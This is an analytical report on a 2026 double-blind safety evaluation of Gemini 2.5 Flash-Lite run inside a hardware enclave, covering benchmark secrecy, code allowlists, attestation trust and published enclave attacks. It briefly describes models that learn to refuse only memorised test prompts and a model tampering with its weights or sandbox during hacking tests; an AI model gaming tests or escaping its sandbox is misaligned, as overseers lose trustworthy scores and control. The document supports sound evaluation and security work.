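The fullest account is *Double Blind Evals*, the technical report that Trask and colleagues released with the announcement. Half of its thirty authors list Google as an affiliation, and the others work for the four partners. Trask lists both Google and OpenMined. Like the account of the 2024 pilot, the report comes entirely from participants.

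### What the secrecy was for

The project's main motive was contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data. Trask and colleagues cite research by Xu and colleagues as showing leaks in roughly half of 31 models. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a news digest that checked several of these citations, found that the study's abstract mentions "substantial instances" but gives no fraction, so "half" may be Trask and colleagues' own reading. They also cite Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that contamination raises scores, more so for larger models.

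Their other example, which they open with, does not fit as well. Singh and colleagues found that one company tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking site, and published the best. MINT Research identifies the company as Meta, which was preparing to release Llama 4. This is selective reporting, and an enclave would not prevent it. A developer could put 27 variants through a double-blind test without seeing any prompts, then announce only the highest score.

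Contamination is especially harmful to safety tests. A model trained on a test's dangerous requests can learn to refuse those exact requests but still answer reworded versions, so its score improves while its behaviour in use hardly changes.

The Gemini model could not have been trained on the test prompts before these runs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) gives its knowledge cutoff as January 2025, and it first received the prompts a year after its release. If AVERI had sent unused prompts through Google's ordinary interface, the first score would have been just as free of contamination, provided Google did not change the model. But Google would then have had the prompts, and nobody could be sure that the next Gemini had not been trained on them. The enclave was meant to keep the prompts usable for testing later models.

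### AILuminate and its reserve prompts

AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether a chatbot gives harmful answers to requests in twelve hazard categories. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the benchmark has over 24,000 prompts per language, half public for practice and half private for the official test. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* describes the usual procedure, in which the tester sends the prompts to the system, records the replies, and has a group of specialised AI models judge which replies break the rules. MLCommons then publishes a grade.

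Each test through a company's interface exposes the private prompts to that company, so MLCommons keeps a reserve of fresh ones to rotate in. The pilot used prompts from this reserve, and Trask and colleagues say that no model had ever processed the reserve's prompts. The selected prompts covered weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

The suppliers wrote the prompts under non-disclosure agreements, and MLCommons did not share them widely even with the working groups that define the hazards. This separation matters because Google helps write the benchmark's rules. KMWorld's *MLCommons introduces AILuminate an important benchmark to measure the safety of LLMs* lists Google among the companies whose experts took part, and AVERI has representatives in the same groups. Google could therefore know what the test covers and how graders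 mark the answers, so the enclave protected only the wording of the prompts.

The report gives two version numbers for the benchmark. The introduction says the prompts came from "AIRR 1.0" (named after the AI Risk and Reliability working group), but the description of the set-up refers to the hazards and violation criteria of "AIRR 1.4". Both could be right if AVERI applied newer marking criteria to older prompts, but Trask and colleagues don't explain the difference. MLCommons requires anyone who quotes an official grade to name the version, but this rule didn't apply to AVERI's run because MLCommons reserves the word "official" for tests that it runs itself. Readers would still need to know the version to compare a result with published AILuminate grades.

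### The two runs

The enclave was a virtual machine on Google Cloud with a single NVIDIA H100 GPU, and Intel TDX encrypted the main processor's memory. The enclave ran under Confidential Space, Google's service for letting several parties combine private data on one machine. It contained PySyft, NVIDIA's attestation software and Google's programs for running Gemini.

Google streamed the weights into the enclave at start-up, and AVERI encrypted its prompts and sent them in. PySyft coordinated the submission and approval of each side's code and assets, and Google's model server produced the replies. AVERI decrypted the replies, and its staff graded them. MINT Research, drawing on a pilot report by AVERI's Carly Tryens, says that the work took place in July and August and that AVERI then gave Google a confidential report containing qualitative findings and some small-scale figures.

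This is simpler than the design that Trask and colleagues propose, in which the enclave scores the answers and sends the evaluator only aggregate results. In AVERI's run, the replies left the enclave and people graded them outside it. Google gave up little by allowing this, since any paying customer can collect Gemini's replies. Because people did the grading, AVERI also had no scoring code to hide from Google.

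No hardware controls what information reaches Google through AVERI's confidential report. A qualitative finding such as "the model explained how to do X when the user claimed to be Y" reveals much of a prompt. AVERI decided what to put in the report, so keeping the prompts secret there depended on AVERI's editing.

Much less is public about the Singapore run. The prompts were meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context, and OpenMined says Google could see neither the prompts nor the replies. Trask and colleagues do not say who graded the replies or whether the set-up was identical. In one respect this run was a better test of double-blind evaluation, because the institute owned its prompts, whereas AVERI used prompts belonging to MLCommons, which had to trust AVERI as well as the enclave.

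### Approving code that one side may not read

Google would not want AVERI to read all of its inference code, but that code handles the prompts in plain text because the model can't answer encrypted prompts.

The solution that Trask and colleagues propose relies on how people write such code. A secret architecture combines ordinary operations from public libraries, such as multiplying matrices and adding lists of numbers. Only the arrangement of these operations is secret, so an owner can hide it and still disclose which operations the architecture uses.

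Here is an imagined and much simplified program that picks the next word of a reply:

```python
def next_word(prompt, model):
    x = torch.embedding(model.words, prompt)
    for layer in model.layers:
        x = ██████████████████████████
        # hidden part calls only: torch.matmul, torch.softmax, torch.add
    return torch.argmax(torch.matmul(x, model.output))
```

The evaluator sees that the program turns the prompt into numbers, passes them through a series of layers and returns the most likely word. The blacked-out line holds the secret, namely what each layer does and in what order. A tool called syft-restrict examines the hidden text when the owner submits it and confirms that it calls only functions on an agreed allowlist. Suppose the owner had written this instead:

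```python
        x = ██████████████████████████
        # hidden part calls: torch.matmul, torch.softmax, requests.post
```

The function `requests.post` sends data to a website. It is not on the list, so the tool rejects the submission without the evaluator needing to know what the owner was trying to send.

If no function on the list can send data out of the enclave, or write it somewhere from which it could leave, then no combination of those functions can either. An evaluator can use the same method to hide its scoring code from the owner, with a list that also excludes functions that could reveal the model.

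The guarantee depends on the list being correct. PyTorch, the library in this example, also has functions for saving files and for passing data between machines, and a reviewer has to exclude all of them. The tool must also handle Python programs that assemble a function's name while running, because a check that only reads the text could miss the call. Trask and colleagues do not describe how syft-restrict deals with this or report any attempt to fool it.

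The allowlist also doesn't stop hidden code from concealing a prompt in its output, but in AVERI's run the output went to AVERI, so a prompt couldn't have leaked that way.

The scheme fails on a third kind of line:

```python
        x = google_fast_layer(x, layer)
```

This code calls the owner's own function, which is not in any public library. The tool can read the function's name but can't determine what it does. If the owner won't disclose the function's source, the evaluator must either reject the code that calls it or trust the owner's description.

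### Google as owner, host and verifier

In the pilot, AVERI had to trust Google about some of the code. Gemini runs on Google's own software, and rewriting it to use only open-source layers would have been too much work for the project. The software therefore kept Google's proprietary functions, and Trask and colleagues acknowledge that "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". AVERI knew about this limitation and accepted it.

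They acknowledge two further departures from their design. First, the operating system inside the enclave is Google's. Its source is open, Google publishes the expected measurements, and an outside party has validated the build process. But each build requires private signing keys, so nobody without the keys can produce an identical file to confirm that it came from the published source. Second, Google's services both signed and verified the attestation report, whereas the design has each participant check the chip maker's signature for itself.

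| Departure | What AVERI could not establish for itself | Effect on Google |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the Gemini software stayed closed | That the program reading its prompts did nothing else with them | None, since Google wrote the software |
| The operating system's builds are not reproducible | That the measured system matched the public source | Very little, since Google builds the system |
| Google's services signed and verified the attestation | That the enclave was genuine and was running the agreed software | Very little, since Google runs the services |

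All three departures affect the evaluator, because Google filled nearly every other role. It owned the model, ran the machine, built the operating system and checked the evidence. The weights also stayed on a Google machine throughout, as they normally would. The pilot's one real gain over a test through the ordinary interface was the secrecy of the prompts, and the evidence is weakest for that secrecy.

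The departures also make one another worse. AVERI could have accepted a closed program inside an enclave that it knew was sealed, because the program would have had no way to leak anything. But to know that the enclave was sealed, AVERI had to rely on an operating system it couldn't rebuild and a verdict from Google.

Cheating the user of an enclave normally takes collusion between the cloud company and the chip maker. In this evaluation, a false report from Google's verification service could have misled AVERI without Intel's help. NVIDIA's attestation software was also present and may have given AVERI some evidence from outside Google, but a GPU's report shows that the GPU is genuine and correctly configured, not which programs the main processor is running. Microsoft hosted the 2024 pilot and did part of the verification, but the problem was milder there because Microsoft did not own the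 model and had no particular reason to want the questions.

Google DeepMind's own announcement mentions none of this. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". It would be more accurate to say that Google had set up the system so that it would not see the prompts, and that AVERI could check part of the set-up.

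AVERI's acceptance is reasonable for a trial, but it is little evidence of how a more suspicious evaluator would decide. AVERI takes no cash from frontier AI companies, and its director, Miles Brundage, said it received no compensation for this work. However, MINT Research notes that AVERI accepts credits for using models from several developers, including Google DeepMind. AVERI also had reason to want the method to succeed. OpenMined thanks Brundage and Isaac of Google DeepMind among the people who guided PySyft over the years. Trask and colleagues record only AVERI's consent, although the owners of the prompts, MLCommons and the Singapore institute, had more to lose from a leak. Both owners presumably knew, since their staff are among the authors.

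### What else stood between the prompts and Google

With part of the code closed to inspection, the safety of the prompts depended mostly on whether that code could reach a network.

Google's model server communicated through Unix domain sockets, which let two programs on the same computer exchange data without using a network. This is encouraging because PySyft could pass prompts to the model server without opening it to outside connections. But these sockets only govern how requests arrive, and a program that receives prompts through one can still open an outgoing connection unless something stops it.

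The enclave's operating system could stop the model server from sending data out. Trask and colleagues write that an enclave's system should have remote login disabled and that outbound messaging in its applications should be removed or restricted. But that advice is part of their general explanation, and they mention no firewall around the model server when they describe the pilot. The enclave had at least one connection to Google at the beginning, which was used to bring in the weights. If that connection closed before the first prompt arrived, the risk would be much smaller, but they do not give the order of events.

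A strict version would not be hard to build. The model server could run in a container with no network connection, only a local socket to PySyft, and the measured software could include that setting. The evaluator would then need to read only the short configuration file and the code that enforces it, however much of Gemini's software stayed hidden. Mithril's AICert had already put its fine-tuning program in a container like this, and Attestable Audits proposed a sandbox for the same purpose. For a model that fits on one machine, a sealed container looks like a better solution to the hidden-code problem than an allowlist, because the owner doesn't have to rewrite anything. Evaluators would still have to trust the operating system, so Google would have to make its builds reproducible or let evaluators check them another way.

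How much this matters depends on the threat. Trask and colleagues emphasize accidental leaks, and the pilot probably protected well against these, since staff could not casually look inside the machine or read its disk. The protection was much weaker against a deliberate attempt by Google to obtain the prompts, and would have depended largely on the fear of being caught. Google also had physical control of the machine, which opens up other attacks. Few people would expect Google to forge an attestation report to obtain AILuminate prompts. But a government using classified methods to test for cyberattack skills, which is the sort of use Isaac and colleagues have in mind, might want stronger protection.

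### Results that nobody published

Isaac and colleagues refer readers to the technical report for the project's "methodology and findings", but the report contains no findings about Gemini, no score for either run and no examples of replies. AVERI's results went to Google in confidence. AILuminate normally produces a public grade, so the public learned less about Gemini from the double-blind test than it would have from an ordinary AILuminate test.

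There may be good reasons for this. A pilot of a method doesn't have to grade the model, and Google might not have agreed to a public score. But the number of prompts is missing too, and it would have been safe to publish. It sets a limit on what any result could mean. If a model gives no harmful answers to n prompts, the true rate of harmful answers to prompts of that kind could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as about

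3 / n

With 100 prompts this is 3%, and with 1,000 it is 0.3%. MINT Research's phrase "small-scale" suggests a number closer to the first.

A reader would also need to know which version of Gemini was running. Flash-Lite can answer directly or "think" first by writing out its reasoning, and the choice affects its safety scores. In the model card, Google DeepMind reports that the model broke its text safety policies more often than the previous Flash-Lite, by 1.2 percentage points without thinking and 3.7 with it. Staff who reviewed the flagged replies judged them false positives or not egregious. The card also lists product-level safety filters. Trask and colleagues do not say whether thinking was on or whether the enclave included those filters. If it did not, AVERI was testing a less protected system than the one customers use.

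The report also doesn't show that the weights in the enclave were the same as those behind Google's public service. AVERI could have made a rough check by sending some harmless, disposable prompts to both and comparing the replies. Small differences would have been likely even with identical weights, because different hardware can round numbers differently.

The report's figure of "less than 5%" overhead comes from a blog post that NVIDIA published in 2023, when the H100's confidential mode was new, and was not measured in the pilot. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* tested the same combination of chips as the pilot and found much larger losses, though Gemini's may have been larger or smaller than those. Google could have measured the overhead without involving AVERI by running Gemini on dummy prompts with the protection off for comparison.

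The report also gives no figures for staff hours, legal work or the run itself to support the claim that legal agreements and code review are now the bottleneck. The claim seems likely for a project with five organisations, and OpenMined thanks Google's security, legal and engineering staff for their part in it.

### A small model, more than a year old

All three announcements call the model "frontier-class", which is generous. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates the preview to 17 June 2025, and Google published the model card for the stable version on 22 July, so the model was about thirteen months old when the partners announced the test. Google designed it for low-cost, high-volume work such as translation and classification.

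Google had already replaced it with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, released as a preview in March 2026. The Decoder's *Google's fastest and cheapest model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got smarter* reports that the new model scored 34 on the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, 12 points above its predecessor. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the score rose from 66.7% to 86.9%. Flash-Lite is the lowest tier in the Gemini range. In May 2026 Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash. thezvi's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Looks Good For How Fast It Is* quotes Google's own figures, in which the model beat the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding and agent benchmarks.

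Google did not treat Flash-Lite as a frontier model when it assessed dangerous capabilities. According to the model card, Google instead tested the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, found that that model reached none of the company's critical levels, and concluded that Flash-Lite was unlikely to reach them either. Theft of Flash-Lite's weights would have hurt Google commercially and embarrassed it, but would hardly have endangered the public.

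Google does not publish the model's size, but the choice of hardware suggests an upper limit. An H100 of this type has 80 gigabytes of memory. If all the weights were on the GPU, the model has fewer than 40 billion parameters at two bytes each, or fewer than 80 billion at one byte. The true limit is lower, because the GPU also needs room for its working data. The test was designed to keep the model secret, but its description reveals something about the model's size. Competitors had probably already guessed as much from the model's speed and price.

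The model card also says Google trained Flash-Lite on its own TPU chips. If Google also serves the model to customers on TPUs, the team had to run it on an unfamiliar kind of processor to use NVIDIA's confidential mode. This might partly explain why replacing the proprietary functions looked like too much work.

### Whether it was the first

The partners differ in how broadly they claim to be first. The title of Google DeepMind's post refers to the world's first double-blind AI evaluations, but the body limits this to proprietary, frontier-class models. Trask and colleagues are the most careful, writing that they believe it was the first use of the technology to keep one organisation's frontier-class proprietary weights and another's closed benchmark mutually secret.

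The broadest version of the claim is doubtful because of medical work that the report cites. MedPerf is an MLCommons platform for testing medical AI on patients' data. Hospitals usually can't send scans to an AI company, so MedPerf sends the model to the hospital and runs it there. Karargyris and colleagues described this method, called federated evaluation, in 2023. It protects the patients but puts the developer's model on someone else's computer. In 2026 Kolga and Mattson reported a version that evaluated encrypted medical imaging models inside Google's Confidential Space, which also hosted the Gemini test. Karargyris and Kolga also co-wrote the Gemini report.

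If those runs also kept the patient data from the models' developers, as MedPerf's purpose implies, they were double-blind evaluations in every relevant sense, though they tested models for reading scans rather than a large commercial language model. OpenMined's statement that every AI evaluation until now had exposed one side is therefore too broad. The other possible precedents are weaker. The 2024 pilot involved two organisations but no secrets, and when EleutherAI let outsiders study a non-public training dataset, only one side had a secret.

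The pilot seems to be the first demonstration to put a commercial language model and somebody else's unreleased test into the same enclave. Getting Google's security and legal staff to approve that is an achievement, even for an old model on Google's own machines, because a large company has now agreed, once, to do what had been only a research design. The pilot did not test whether a company would let such a model onto a cloud that it doesn't control.

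### Larger models and harder tests

Trask and colleagues name GPU clusters with encrypted connections as a next step. They also name deferred execution, which OpenMined was already developing in 2024 to hide a model's architecture.

The allowlist would be harder to apply to a model that runs on a cluster, because its central rule is that hidden code may not call functions that use a network. When a model is spread over several machines, each machine computes part of a layer and sends its results to the others, so the secret inference code has to use a network. The allowlist would have to permit those functions, and something else would have to ensure that the results go only to other machines in the enclave. A control similar to a firewall could do this.

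The report also speculates about using enclaves to test advanced models on skills such as hacking. It suggests that if a model tried to alter its weights or its sandbox, the enclave's hash would stop matching the attestation and the machine would halt at once. Attestation as the report describes it elsewhere does not work like this, because changing a program in memory after it loads does not change a measurement already taken. To catch a model tampering with its surroundings, the software would need to keep checking itself while it runs and shut down if a check fails. Developers could add both features, but neither is reported for the Gemini pilot.

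## How far the hardware guarantee can be trusted

An enclave reduces the number of parties a user has to trust, but not to zero. Faults in the software inside an enclave can give the host access without the chip maker's help, and researchers have shown since 2025 that someone with physical access to the machine can also defeat the protections. Trask and colleagues therefore overstate the protection when they argue that cheating an enclave's users would take collusion between the cloud company and the chip maker.

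Whether an enclave is secure enough depends on how much the secret inside it is worth. Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, which aims to ensure that breaking in is not "an economically or logically viable attack". By that standard, an enclave could be secure enough for a few hundred test prompts but not for the weights of a leading model.

### What the parties have to trust

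The hardware guarantee depends first on the chip maker's keys. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that anyone who holds a chip's secret key, or can certify a new one, could sign a valid attestation report for any software without having the chip. Gloria Z wrote this analysis on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI, and it does not necessarily reflect MIRI's views.

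A confidential GPU adds a second chip maker, so a test on an H100 relies on NVIDIA's keys and firmware as well as Intel's or AMD's. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. This stops a host from substituting its own firmware but doesn't let outsiders read NVIDIA's. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), the GPU's kernel module is the only open-source part of the system.

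The guarantee also depends on the software that the enclave measures. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, states in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that no current cloud service for confidential virtual machines lets customers check the whole start-up sequence. The cloud company supplies the first code that runs, and often neither publishes it nor lets customers replace it. Google's unreproducible builds in the Gemini pilot were an example of this common problem.

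Somebody also has to verify the report, and it can be someone other than the host. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks an enclave's processor and its NVIDIA GPUs together. Anyone using an Intel enclave already depends on Intel, so the service would not add another company to depend on.

The last party is whoever runs the key server, which releases the decryption key for the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a cloud company running the server could bypass its rules and decrypt the weights itself, so the model owner should keep control of the server. The owner also has to keep the server's rules up to date. If the server still accepts an enclave version with a known flaw, an attacker can start that old version and have it request the key.

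### What auditors found in WhatsApp's enclaves

The best public evidence of how enclaves fail in practice comes from a security review of WhatsApp's AI message summaries. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, can't read them, but an AI model needs the unencrypted text to summarise them. Meta therefore runs the model in enclaves built on AMD's SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, the same combination that OpenMined used in its 2024 pilot. Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to look for flaws before launch.

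Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues from twelve weeks of effort: 8 of high severity, 4 medium, 4 low and 12 informational. The firm later described four of the high-severity issues in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*.

| Fault | What it could have allowed | Meta's fix |
|---|---|---|
| The enclave loaded configuration settings after the measurement | A Meta insider could have made the enclave run malicious code while its attestation still looked valid | Strict checks on the settings |
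| The measurement left out tables describing the machine's hardware | A malicious host could have gained access to protected memory | A new bootloader that verifies the tables, so that tampering changes the measurement |
| The system believed the firmware's own claim about its security patches | Compromised old firmware could have passed as up to date | A check against AMD's signed certificate |
| Attestation reports had no nonce or timestamp | An attacker who broke into one enclave could have reused its report indefinitely | A fresh value from each connection in every report |

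The first two faults are unmeasured inputs, data that affects what the enclave does but is missing from the hash, and the other two are missing checks. In all four cases, a user would have seen a valid signature from a genuine chip. The missing nonce resembles a finding in the audit of BlindAI two years earlier, so even the basic steps are easy to get wrong.

Meta fully fixed 16 of the issues before launch and partly fixed 4. It deliberately left the other 8 unfixed, all of low or informational severity, and gave a reason for each. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) records that a second firm also examined the system. heise online's *Writing Help* counts 49 vulnerabilities across the two audits, but at least 12 of those were informational and some may overlap.

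Trail of Bits concluded that the faults lay in how Meta had built the system, not in the idea of an enclave. That is encouraging, since engineers can fix such faults. But Meta is a rich company that set out to build a private system, and the auditors still found eight serious problems. An evaluation team working to a deadline would probably make similar mistakes. In the Gemini pilot, verification keys and security settings entered the enclave at start-up along with the weights. Inputs of this kind caused trouble at WhatsApp, and Trask and colleagues don't say whether the measurement covered the ones in the pilot.

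Trail of Bits also thinks negative testing, deliberately feeding a system bad inputs or making its parts misbehave, would have caught many of the faults. The published accounts of OpenMined's two pilots don't describe any tests of that kind.

### ANSSI's advice

ANSSI published its position in October 2025. It supports using enclaves as an extra layer of defence but rejects the stronger claim, common in marketing, that they make a rented machine as safe as one's own. It considers four kinds of attacker:

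- Another customer on the same machine. Ordinary virtual machines should already keep this attacker out, and an enclave makes it harder to exploit any gaps.
- A malicious administrator at the cloud company. Enclaves exist mainly to stop this attacker, but they work only if the user attests all the software and hardens it against a hostile host.
- Someone with physical access to the server, which includes the cloud company itself. The chip makers exclude physical attacks from what they promise to prevent.
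- The manufacturer, someone in its supply chain, or a state able to coerce it. The chip makers exclude these attackers too.

ANSSI judges the technology "not secure enough" against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks. One reason is the gap in start-up checks. Another is that researchers have regularly got around the protections in the ten years they have existed. Vendors also do not promise to prevent some leaks, such as those that reveal a program's secrets through its pattern of memory use. No independent laboratory has certified any of these platforms under the Common Criteria, the main international scheme for evaluating security products, and the scheme has no profile for this use.

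ANSSI advises users who distrust their cloud provider to find one they trust or to run their own hardware in a guarded building. That is sound advice for a bank or a hospital, which has only its own data to protect, but it doesn't work for double-blind testing, because if either party supplies the hardware, the other party's secret ends up on it.

### Physical access and the chip makers' response

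Since 2025, several research teams have shown that someone with physical access to a server can defeat the protections of current enclaves. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* lists the affected technologies as Intel's SGX and TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's confidential computing. Every GPU-based evaluation demonstration that relied on an enclave used NVIDIA's technology.

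AMD and Intel responded on 28 October 2025, and neither disputed the result. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that researchers had exposed encrypted data on a running machine. AMD plans no fix because it does not count physical attacks among the threats SEV-SNP is meant to stop. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. These notices contradict Trask and colleagues' statement that a cloud company could not recover an enclave's data even by physically inspecting the memory.

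The chip makers treat software attacks differently from physical ones. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a flaw in some newer chips that could let a host administrator interfere with an enclave, and AMD has released or scheduled fixes. In December 2025, AMD also released protective updates for a problem that requires physical access, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, even though it considered the attack out of scope.

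Newer hardware has not solved the problem so far. According to Intel's notice, earlier physical attacks had worked only on its third-generation Xeon server chips, but the latest research extended them to the fourth and fifth generations and to Xeon 6. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs can encrypt their link to the processor in hardware, which Nertney and Mandakolathur describe as a safeguard against physical attacks on that link. Both chips, and any switch between them, must support the feature. But the GPU still depends on the processor's enclave, so encrypting the link helps little once an attacker has broken that enclave.

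For now, the remedy is to restrict physical access to the machine. Locked cages and cameras deter a rogue technician, but not the company that owns the building. Remote users also need to know which building the machine is in, because an attestation report proves that a chip is genuine but not that it is physically secure. After the audit, Meta added controls on which processors its system trusts and published a list of authorised hosts in an outside log. An evaluator could ask for similar measures.

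Intel and AMD say their enclaves do not protect against physical attack. This gap matters most for the most dangerous models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report that sets five security levels for model weights. For the top two, which aim to withstand state-backed thieves, RAND strongly recommends enclaves and specifies that they include protection against physical attack.

### Whose machine to use

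The choice of host therefore determines whose secret is at greater risk. A party that rents the enclave from a cloud company gains only the power to switch it off, but a party that keeps the machine in its own building also has physical access to it.

| Host | Most exposed secret | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | The evaluator's prompts | The owner has physical access and a possible motive to read them |
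| Evaluator | The weights | The evaluator has physical access, and its building may be easier to rob |
| Neutral cloud company | Both, but to the cloud company and not to the other party | The cloud company has physical access and usually supplies the start-up code |
| Government site | The weights if the government is also the evaluator; otherwise both | The state has physical access and may be able to put pressure on the chip maker |

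Leaked prompts are a smaller loss than stolen weights, which a developer can't recall. An evaluator can write new prompts, although it may not notice the leak until the old ones have inflated some scores. Developers will therefore probably insist on hosting tests of their best models themselves, as Google did with a much less valuable model, which will leave the prompts with the weaker protection.

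A neutral cloud company looks like the best compromise for ordinary commercial tests. It has little use for the prompts, and a proven theft would damage its business. To be neutral, it must not develop competing models or have a stake in the developer, which narrows the choice.

A government site makes the most sense when the prompts are classified. A state testing for weapons knowledge is unlikely to put its questions on a company's machine, and its own facility can have the guards and dedicated hardware that ANSSI recommends. The developer then has to accept the risk to its weights. It might do so for its own government, which has other ways to compel it, but it would have much more reason to refuse a foreign government.

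*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes that states that distrust each other could also use a data centre on neutral ground, with hardware and code that both sides have verified. Inspectors could watch the installation, and the machines could answer coded signals every few seconds so that nobody could tamper with them unnoticed. This directly addresses the risk of physical access, but the data centre would be slow and expensive to set up, and hard to justify for a chatbot benchmark.

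### Rival states and friendly auditors

In an analysis for MIRI, Gloria Z considers whether enclaves could help verify a treaty that limits dangerous AI. The analysis gives more reason for hope than its list of problems suggests. Apple, Google, Meta and Tinfoil already offer private AI services in which the user's software checks an enclave's attestation before sending any data. An inspector could run much the same check, so the commercial market would pay for much of the inspection system.

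The analysis sorts the obstacles by how hard they are to remove. Software bugs, incomplete measurements and even physical attacks have known remedies, and years of adversarial testing should reduce them. Reproducible builds and open chip designs are possible but need companies to commit money and effort. Two problems have no settled solution. One is reliance on a few chip makers' keys, which rival states may not accept, particularly if all the chip makers are based in one of them. The other is that an enclave can prove what it is running but not what the rest of the data centre is doing.

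A rough calculation in the post shows why completeness matters. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations per second, and its operator hides 1% of that capacity. MIRI's proposed treaty sets a strict threshold of 10^24 operations, which the hidden share would reach in

10^24 ÷ (100 × 10^15) = 10^7 seconds

or about 116 days. An evaluation largely escapes this problem, since the evaluator needs to know only that one enclave is genuine.

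Gloria Z is probably too optimistic about physical attacks. They may be preventable in principle, but AMD and Intel have declined to take responsibility for them, and Gloria Z concedes that companies gain little by defending their products against extreme adversaries. Harack and colleagues are more cautious, writing that a state with strong cyber capabilities might well find exploitable flaws in confidential computing.

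The demonstrations can be defended against these objections because their participants were not rival states. A government hiding a weapons programme might spend years and large sums on defeating an enclave. A company that wants a better safety score would have to order its own staff to break into a machine, in breach of contract, to obtain prompts that the evaluator could replace. AVERI's acceptance of the Gemini set-up makes sense on this view. Miles Brundage, AVERI's director, also co-wrote Harack and colleagues' report. The two positions are compatible because the same enclave can be adequate between a company and its evaluator but inadequate between rival states.

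The reply is limited, because parties that fully trusted each other could rely on a contract and would not need an enclave. Between friendly parties, an enclave is mainly useful for preventing accidents, so that any leak has to be deliberate. The parties may also become less friendly once a bad result could delay a product worth billions. Trust between them does much less to protect weights than prompts, because a developer that trusts its evaluator completely still has to worry about who else might get into the evaluator's building.

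## What the demonstrations left out of a frontier model evaluation

The table compares six of the systems using the questions from the opening section. It omits AICert, whose host could read the machine's memory, and PAL\*M, which is similar to Attestable Audits but uses a GPU.

| | Model | Secrets at risk | Hardware | Who read the code | Who checked the attestation | What left the enclave | Published result |
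|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIGovTool, 2023 | COVIDNet, a small image classifier | None | Intel SGX, no GPU | No review described | The model owner's server | Answers and requests for more queries | None; a demo of the controls |
| OpenMined pilot, 2024 | GPT-2, at most 1.5 billion parameters | None | AMD SEV-SNP, one H100 | Staff on both sides | PySyft, through Microsoft's and NVIDIA's services | Results, to the researcher only | Timings, no score |
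| TRUCE, 2024 | Up to 7 billion parameters | None | One H100 | No review described | No check described | Results for a leaderboard | Timings, no scores |
| Attestable Audits, 2025 | 8 billion parameters at 4 bits | None | AWS Nitro, no GPU | A regulator, in the design only | Provider, auditor and users, in the design only | One aggregate result | Scores and timings |
| Pour Demain, 2026 | GLM-5.1, 744 billion parameters | None | Eight H200s | No review described | Not stated | Activations, under undisclosed rules | Timings, no safety finding |
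| Gemini test, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, size undisclosed | Weights and prompts | Intel TDX, one H100 | AVERI could read only part of Google's code | Google's services | Replies, to the evaluator | None |

No demonstration had everything a frontier evaluation would need. Only the Gemini test put real secrets at risk, and it produced no public score. The model Pour Demain ran was by far the largest, but its weights were public.

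The tests were also simple. The evaluators sent prompts and collected replies, scores or activations. None of the language models had access to tools.

### How outside evaluators test frontier models

Government institutes do much more than this. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written when the institute was about a year old, lists automated question sets, agent tasks, manual probing by experts, and studies of how much a model helps people with a task. The institute's tests take from a few days to several weeks, depending on their depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access as often limited to a black-box interface, so much of this work needs no deeper access than AVERI had to Gemini.

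The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) finished its assessment of the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after the Chinese company Z.ai released it. The assessment covered the model's capabilities, security and safeguards, and compared it with earlier American and Chinese models. Because the weights are public, CAISI did not need Z.ai's help to run the model. An enclave for closed models would have to support a similar range of work at a similar speed.

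Much current testing involves agents. An agent is a language model connected to a scaffold, a program that carries out the model's commands, shows it the results and prompts it for the next step. In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, government institutes gave two agents about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools to test whether they would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. The better agent passed at most about 57% of the tasks in any language. The best pass rates for particular kinds of risk were around 60–70%, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise based on conversations. The models and topics differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a chatbot test such as AILuminate may be a poor guide to how the same model behaves as an agent.

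Long agent tasks could probably run today with only the model inside the enclave. AVERI encrypted its prompts, sent them into the enclave and decrypted the replies. An agent task repeats that exchange many times, with the scaffold and tools on the evaluator's machines. The model outputs commands as text, the evaluator's machines run them, and the results go back in as the next prompt. This arrangement also keeps the scaffold secret from the developer. The developer has to let every reply leave the enclave, as it already does for paying customers.

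The enclave also has to be fast. In the exercise's hacking tests, each model had ten attempts at a task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The Attestable Audits prototype, at 1.84 tokens per second, would take almost 16 days to write 2.5 million tokens. A confidential GPU largely solves this problem.

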